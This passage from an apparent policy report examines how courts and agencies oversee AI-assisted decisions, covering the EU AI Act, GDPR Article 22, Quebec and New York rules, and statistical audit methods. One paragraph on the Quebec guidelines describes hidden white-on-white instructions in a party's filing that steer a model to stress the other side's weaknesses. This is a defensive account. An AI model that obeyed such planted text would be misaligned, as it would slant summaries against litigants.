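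Disclosure does not always reduce trust. In advertising research, it had both positive and negative effects. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, compared news articles with no disclosure, one line and a detailed account, and found that not every disclosure reduced trust. Their study had only 40 participants, and a litigant cannot switch courts the way a reader can switch newspapers.

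The experiments on human review are closer to the legal setting, because some participants read about a judge who had used AI and others about a judge who had not. Fairness ratings were similar, which suggests that a court can disclose AI assistance without seeming much less fair if it also explains that a human decided. But the studies that found less trust in AI-assisted judges suggest that disclosure may sometimes reduce trust. A court could test its own wording by randomly varying the notice it sends to parties.

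Lower trust is not always a bad result, because claimants ought to trust an agency's summaries less if they often leave out important facts. A notice containing only the sentence "AI assisted with this decision" gives a claimant little to act on. A notice that includes the AI summary of her statement is more useful, even if she trusts the agency less after reading it.

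## What oversight rules require, and how to set the level of scrutiny

Someone should check AI's work on a case before the claimant learns that AI was used. Most rules that courts and agencies follow identify who is responsible for this check, but few require evidence that it finds mistakes.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In the courts, these are systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Other categories cover public benefits and migration. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts, and its companion guides *Essential Services* and *Migration, asylum and border control management* do the same for benefits and asylum:

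| Area | High-risk | Exempt or outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Drafting judgments, small-claims decisions or payment orders; choosing precedents to fit the facts of a case | Transcribing hearings; assigning cases by workload; proofreading a judge's text |
| Benefits | Recommending whether to grant a benefit; flagging claims for fraud checks; answering an official's legal questions about a claim | Translating applications; summarising medical reports, if the official also reviews the relevant information in them |
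| Asylum | Assessing whether an applicant's account is plausible; finding discrepancies that bear on credibility | Transcribing interviews; writing neutral summaries that give no advice |

The examples for these areas do not include a tool for drafting regulations. A ministry that used a model to write a safety regulation would probably not have to meet the high-risk duties for that task, although the regulation could affect more people than any single judgment.

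The exemption for asylum summaries is harder to defend. A summary loses it by adding new material, assessing credibility or linking the applicant's statements to the law, so a summary could leave out the most important event in her account and still be exempt. The benefits exemption is safer because it applies only if the official reviews the underlying reports.

The Commission also exempts a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual points the draft does not address. This sensibly encourages judges to decide first and use AI to look for gaps afterwards. Models are poor at finding omissions, so an empty list is weak evidence that the draft is complete, but a correct warning could still save a claimant's case.

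These examples are guidance, and courts may interpret the Act differently. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also went out for consultation.

### The duty to be aware of automation bias

The official text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, and can remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias.

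They point out that the Act places this duty on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The deployer, such as a court or agency, has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the deployer controls many causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides how much time an official has to review each file.

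Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the duty as a matter of displaying a notice. They argue that the Act demands more because it requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that deployers should share the duty where they control the causes. Their reading is reasonable, but no court appears to have tested it.

Measures against automation bias can also go too far. A provider could comply by making reviewers suspicious of everything the system produces, but they would then introduce errors into more of the drafts that were already correct. Under the remaining-error formula given earlier, this can cancel the benefit of catching the system's errors.

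The duty will be difficult to enforce, because one wrong approval does not show that the official trusted the machine too much. She might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine officials' working conditions and the times at which they approved decisions. They add that only another legal procedure can establish whether a judicial decision was correct. That is persuasive for hard cases, but less so for a debt that is plainly too old to collect, where an auditor can compare the date with the time limit.

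The Act is more specific elsewhere. *EU AI Act human oversight* describes a rule that two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, and notes that the Act specifies a number of reviewers nowhere else. The Act has no similar rule for draft judgments.

Courts and agencies have time to design better checks because an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's main high-risk duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date for the list of high-risk uses that includes courts, benefits and migration. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

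### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards.

After the *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, an agency may not be able to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed the scores to lenders. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

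By the same reasoning, a model's recommendation to refuse a benefit could count as the decision if officials routinely sign whatever it recommends. It is unclear how much independent work an official must do to avoid this. An agency could point to the recommendations its officials rejected, but a low rejection rate may mean either that officials are not checking or that the tool is usually right. Evidence of what officials read before signing would be more useful.

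### Quebec's limits on drafting reasons

A Quebec court has applied a stricter rule to judging. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec set aside a labour arbitrator's award. According to The Tribune's opinion article *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, the award cited precedents that did not exist, and Sheehan ruled that the arbitrator could not delegate his power to decide.

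Blake (2026) draws the broader lesson in her title, *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*. She reports that the court also considered AI's rigid, programmed logic incompatible with discretion. That description fits older software better than a language model, which may rule for opposite sides when asked the same question twice. Invented precedents are a strong reason to annul an award, but they do not settle what should happen when someone decides a case herself and has a model write accurate reasons.

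A few months later, the province's four judicial courts adopted common guidelines for judges, as announced in Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). The guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, state that judges must not use AI to determine an outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate reasons. But the text presents these rules as recommendations, so their wording is stricter than their legal force.

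Judges may consider using AI for a few supporting tasks, including correcting the language of their own texts (except draft judgments), building a chronology from facts they have already identified, searching a particular document, and producing a purely descriptive summary. They must verify everything against the source, and they cannot blame the tool for a mistake.

The guidelines allow AI to report what someone said, when and in what order, but leave the judge to decide what is relevant. This distinction works for a transcript but not for a summary, because condensing two pages into one sentence requires choosing what to leave out, so the requirement to go back to the source matters more than the label "descriptive".

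The confidentiality rules narrow the permitted uses further. Judges should not give a tool their draft judgments, their notes on a current case or legally protected information. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material from a case under deliberation falls outside these categories. The courts had no approved tool of their own when they adopted the guidelines, although the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a supervised experiment. The court began the experiment after learning that several judges were already using AI tools without institutional oversight.

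The guidelines also warn that a party's document can contain hidden instructions that influence a model, such as white text on a white background telling it to stress the weaknesses of the other side's case. Fact-checking may not reveal this, because every sentence of the resulting summary could still be true. A court can reduce the risk by extracting only the visible text before giving a document to a model.

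### Federal courts and New York

In 2025, the US federal judiciary's administrative office sent courts interim guidance, cautioning against delegating core judicial functions to AI and recommending that users verify its output. Much still depends on the individual judge. Judge Rodriguez requires staff to get his approval for new tools and to check AI-generated content using the legal databases Westlaw or Lexis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Judge Goddard uses AI for first drafts of some orders and has written guidelines for her chambers.

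Under New York's AI policy for state judges and court staff, general-purpose AI tools are "not suitable" for legal writing and research because they may invent or misstate sources. Staff may use other tools that the courts' technology division has approved, but *From Process to Evidence* points out that approval means only that a product is technically safe, not that it is good at a task such as summarising a benefits file. The courts keep the prompts that judges and staff write, and these records are open to audit and disclosure.

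A separate New York rule, in force since June 2026, concerns lawyers and people who represent themselves. It contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. If a judge adopts it, anyone filing a document written with AI must review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated material. By signing the document, the filer certifies that the review took place.

*From Process to Evidence* argues that rules like these rely on procedure instead of evidence, because they require people to check AI output without establishing how often a tool fails at a given task or how often reviewers notice the failures. One lawyer in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* filed hallucinated material even though their firm's written rules required staff to verify AI output independently. Those rules did not specify how much verification the task needed.

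A New York bill, S.10741, would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated legal authority. Using AI would not by itself be misconduct, as Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) explains despite its headline. The state's judicial conduct commission would consider how serious the errors were, whether they affected the result, what verification procedures or training applied, and whether the judge repeated the errors or corrected them promptly.

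The bill would give judges a strong reason to look up every citation. It would do little for a claimant whose phone call is missing from a draft, because it addresses fabricated authorities, not omitted facts.

| Rule | Who is responsible | What they must do | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer; the deployer assigns trained people with authority | Make effective oversight possible | No specific test; depends on the meaning of "effective" |
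| GDPR Article 22 | Organisation making the decision | Avoid fully automated decisions unless an exception applies | Not required |
| Quebec guidelines | Judge | Verify all AI output against the source | Not required |
| New York court policy | Judges and court staff | Follow limits on tools and complete training | Not required, though saved prompts permit audits |
| S.10741 (bill) | Judge | Avoid knowing or reckless use of fabricated authority | Not required; verification procedures affect how the commission treats a violation |

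Green's proposal goes further than any of these rules. Before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to show that their form of human review works.

### Five features of a decision

A court or agency that wants to match its checks to the risk needs to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them in time. *From Process to Evidence* calls for evidence on all three, but a court rarely has it when it first adopts a tool. Five features of the decision can guide it until then:

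1. **Harm if wrong.** A mistaken hearing time may waste a morning, but a mistaken asylum refusal may cost a life. The greater the harm, the fewer errors an agency can accept.
2. **Reversibility.** A refund can correct an overpayment, although not the months a family spent without the money. It also matters whether the person affected would notice the mistake and be able to challenge it.
3. **Cost of verification.** If an official can confirm an output in seconds, she can check every case. If she has to read 300 pages to do so, a rule requiring her to "verify" it will fail unless the agency gives her the time.
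4. **Discretion.** Looking for factual mistakes works when there is a correct answer. When the law allows more than one outcome, two opposite drafts can both pass, so the official has to make the choice herself.
5. **Number of cases sharing one system.** A flaw in a widely used system harms more people. But the agency can also spread the cost of careful testing over more cases.

An agency should not add these features into a single score, because ease of checking does not make up for the risk of sending someone back to danger. It should decide how many errors are tolerable based on harm and reversibility. The effort verification takes, the amount of discretion and the number of cases then help determine which checks can keep errors below that level.

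### Four decisions compared

| Feature | Scheduling order | Default judgment | Asylum refusal | Safety regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Usually small | Loss of wages or savings | Possible persecution or death | Possible injuries or deaths |
| Reversibility | Easy if someone notices | Possible, but many defendants never respond | Often impossible after removal | Slow, and too late for those already hurt |
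| Cost of verification | Seconds | Minutes | Hours | Weeks of expert work |
| Discretion | Little | Little | Much judgment about credibility and risk | Much, especially in weighing safety against cost |
| Cases sharing the system | Thousands | Tens of thousands | Thousands | One text governs everyone it covers |
| Reasonable use of AI | Issue routine orders | Recommend an answer on each requirement | Search the file and check the official's draft | Suggest options and draft clauses after officials choose the aims |

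A model could safely issue most scheduling orders, because ordinary software can check that the courtroom is free and the date is not a holiday, and the parties can ask for a change. The exception is an order whose date could decide the case. For example, a person without a lawyer may lose by default if she misses a hearing, so an official should check that she received the notice and had enough time to respond.

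Every default judgment needs a check, because the defendant is usually absent and the claimant has no reason to object. The questions are mostly factual, such as the date of the last payment and whether the amount matches the contract, so they suit a model that links each answer to the evidence. An official should use the linked documents to confirm that each requirement is met, and refuse judgment if evidence is missing. The court should also audit a random sample, since the attorneys in Los Angeles missed serious defects despite reviewing every request.

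For an asylum refusal, the official should read the full interview and form her own view before she sees any AI summary or draft. Credibility may depend on how one answer relates to another forty pages later, and a mistake may be impossible to correct. A model can still help by searching country reports or looking for evidence that the official's draft overlooks. The applicant should be able to appeal to a human before removal. These checks reduce the time AI saves, but the stakes justify them.

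An agency may have only one safety regulation to check, so it cannot redo a random sample. Engineers, lawyers and economists need to read the whole text and trace its definitions, and officials need to record the value choices. For example, requiring a stronger pipeline may prevent deaths but raise heating bills. A model can calculate several versions of that trade-off, but officials have to choose one and explain their choice to the public.

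### What each check can catch

No single check covers fabrications, omissions, anchoring and value choices. An agency therefore has to combine checks according to the failures it expects:

| Check | Main failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the draft | Anchoring | Tested outside law; suggested to judges in Quebec |
| Insert known errors | Inattentive review | Tested on models; airports use it with baggage screeners |
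| Redo a random sample independently | Errors that ordinary review misses | Audits of Los Angeles default judgments found such errors |
| Swap the order of the arguments | Order effects | Tested on models |
| Draft both outcomes | Hidden value choices | Proposed by Volokh; not part of the trials described above |
| Keep logs and disclose AI use | Undocumented reliance on AI; omissions the parties can spot | In use; logs revealed how officials had chosen grants to cancel |
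| Allow appeal to a person | Mistakes in an individual case | In use, but successful appeals did not stop Robodebt |

The official reads the file and writes down the outcome she favours and the facts that decide it before opening the AI draft. The software can lock the draft until she has done so. The optional checklist from the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec includes a similar question about whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it.

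Experiments outside law have found that people accept wrong advice less often if they give their own answer before seeing it. But an official who has to answer before seeing the draft can just skim the file and type "refuse", so the record should include her reasons. The agency can use these records to check how often officials change their minds after reading a draft. If most changes are towards refusal, someone should examine whether the drafts contain better reasons or are just making officials more likely to refuse.

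A supervisor can test a reviewer by secretly adding known errors to some drafts and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 30 out of 40, the estimated detection rate is 75%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between about 59% and 87%. Software must stop the altered drafts from reaching the public.

The planted errors need to resemble real ones. A reviewer may catch every invented precedent and still not notice that a summary leaves out a phone call, so the test should include omissions. It should also include drafts that experts have confirmed as correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The results provide the two reviewer figures used in the remaining-error formula.

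This method works even when nobody knows the overall error rate, because the supervisor knows which errors she planted. It is less useful for value choices, where there may be no error to plant.

In an independent redo, a second official decides a case from the original file without seeing the AI output or the first decision. The cases must be selected at random. If managers choose them, they may avoid difficult files, and if the agency redoes only appealed cases, it will learn little about people who gave up without appealing.

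In hard cases, a different result is not necessarily a mistake, so the agency should also have pairs of officials decide some cases without AI to see how often they disagree. If they disagree 15% of the time, and AI-assisted decisions differ from unaided ones at the same rate, that rate is no sign that AI has made decisions worse. The agency should still check whether the differences consistently go in one direction, because AI could make decisions harsher without increasing the number of disagreements.

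**Swapped arguments.** When a model recommends an outcome, software can run the case twice, reversing the order of the two sides' arguments the second time. If the recommendation changes, an official decides the case without it. This test would send most cases back to officials if the model were the least consistent one in the persuadability experiment. When the recommendation stays the same, the test takes almost no staff time. But a model that always resolves doubts against claimants would pass, because its answer would be the same in either order.

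An AI can draft the best case for each outcome. A judge deciding whether to allow a late appeal can then compare the two drafts and see where they diverge, for example over who should lose when a phone log is incomplete. She should get the drafts in random order and read both before choosing.

The model needs the original file for each draft, because two drafts based on the same faulty summary would share its omissions. Reading two drafts takes longer than reading one, so this check makes most sense in close cases where the official has real discretion.

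**Logs and disclosure.** A useful log contains the model version, the instructions, the documents supplied, the draft and the reviewer's changes. It can also include how long the reviewer had the file open. If she had a 50-page transcript open for only two minutes, that is strong evidence that she did not read it. A longer time, such as an hour, is weak evidence that she did, because she may have been doing something else while the file was open.

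Disclosure can let someone who already knows the facts check for errors. If the agency sends a claimant the summary of her statement before it decides, she can point out that it omits her phone call. This is one of the easiest ways to find an omission. A claimant who reads little English will need a translation or an interpreter, which the agency has to provide, and enough time to answer.

**Appeal to a person.** The official who hears an appeal should start from the original case file. If she relies on the same AI summary, she may repeat the mistake that led to the appeal. A right of appeal protects only the people who use it, so after a successful appeal the agency should check other files for the same fault. Robodebt's managers failed to do this.

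### What a clean sample proves

The number of cases an agency has to redo depends on the error rate it is willing to accept. If 1% of its decisions contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen cases is:

0.99^n

If the rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of finding none in 299 cases would be just below 5%. So if an agency redoes about 300 cases and finds no serious error, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

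Finding an error means that the agency needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The agency should choose the sample size and define "serious error" before it starts. Otherwise, managers could keep adding cases until the result looked good, or decide afterwards that an embarrassing mistake was minor.

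The auditors must also be able to recognise errors. If they catch only 80% of serious ones, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.25% instead of 1%. Having several people decide each case independently would help, as long as they don't all miss the same errors.

Even a rate of serious errors just below 1% may be too high. In an agency that decides 30,000 cases a year, it would mean almost 300 seriously wrong decisions. That might be tolerable for hearing dates that anyone can change, but it would be very hard to justify for asylum refusals.

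### Whether checking cancels the savings

Careful review may take as long as doing the work without AI, a problem that *From Process to Evidence* calls the "verification-value paradox". Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec also acknowledge that the need for checks can cancel apparent efficiency gains.

The figures from the Los Angeles default judgments show the scale of the problem. Applied to 30,000 cases a year, they give these totals:

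| Review | Calculation | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check of every case | 30,000 × 4 minutes | 2,000 hours |
| Careful review of every case | 30,000 × 14.1 minutes | 7,050 hours |
| Careful review of 300 random cases | 300 × 14.1 minutes | 70.5 hours |

Suppose a model saves a court ten minutes on each case, or 5,000 hours a year. Carefully reviewing every case, at 14.1 minutes each, would take 2,050 hours more than the model saved. Auditing only 300 cases would keep more than 98% of the saving. If three people reviewed each sampled file, as in the Los Angeles audit, the audit would take about 212 hours, still a small share of the time saved.

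Sampling is a good answer to the objection when there are many similar cases. It would have exposed the problem in Los Angeles, where the auditors found that the court should have refused about 4% of the judgments. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain 12 such judgments on average.

But an audit measures errors without correcting those outside the sample. The other 29,700 defendants benefit only if the court acts on the findings, for example by repairing the system or reopening similar cases. Sampling therefore cannot replace individual review where one mistake could do severe and permanent harm.

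Checking a sample also saves less work in a small office. An agency with only 500 cases a year would have to redo about 225 of them and find no errors to show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% were seriously wrong. It may be simpler for such an office to review every case properly or not to delegate the decision.

A random sample can also miss errors concentrated in rare cases. Suppose that 150 of the 30,000 files involve misleading advice by phone, and the model gets every one of them wrong. The overall error rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of including none of these files (0.995^300). The agency could then report an excellent result even though the system failed everyone in that group.

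If officials know about the group, they can review it separately. Redoing all 150 files would take about 35 hours at the careful pace. The same approach would suit claimants who need an interpreter, people without lawyers, and cases under a new law. The agency should also draw a new sample when it changes models, since the old result describes software it no longer uses.

Officials cannot set aside a group that nobody has thought of. Software that flags unusual files may help, but it can miss a case that looks ordinary until someone reads the second page of a letter. Complaints, successful appeals and reports from frontline staff can also reveal such groups, but this helps only if the agency adds similar cases to its next audit and goes back to the people it has already refused.
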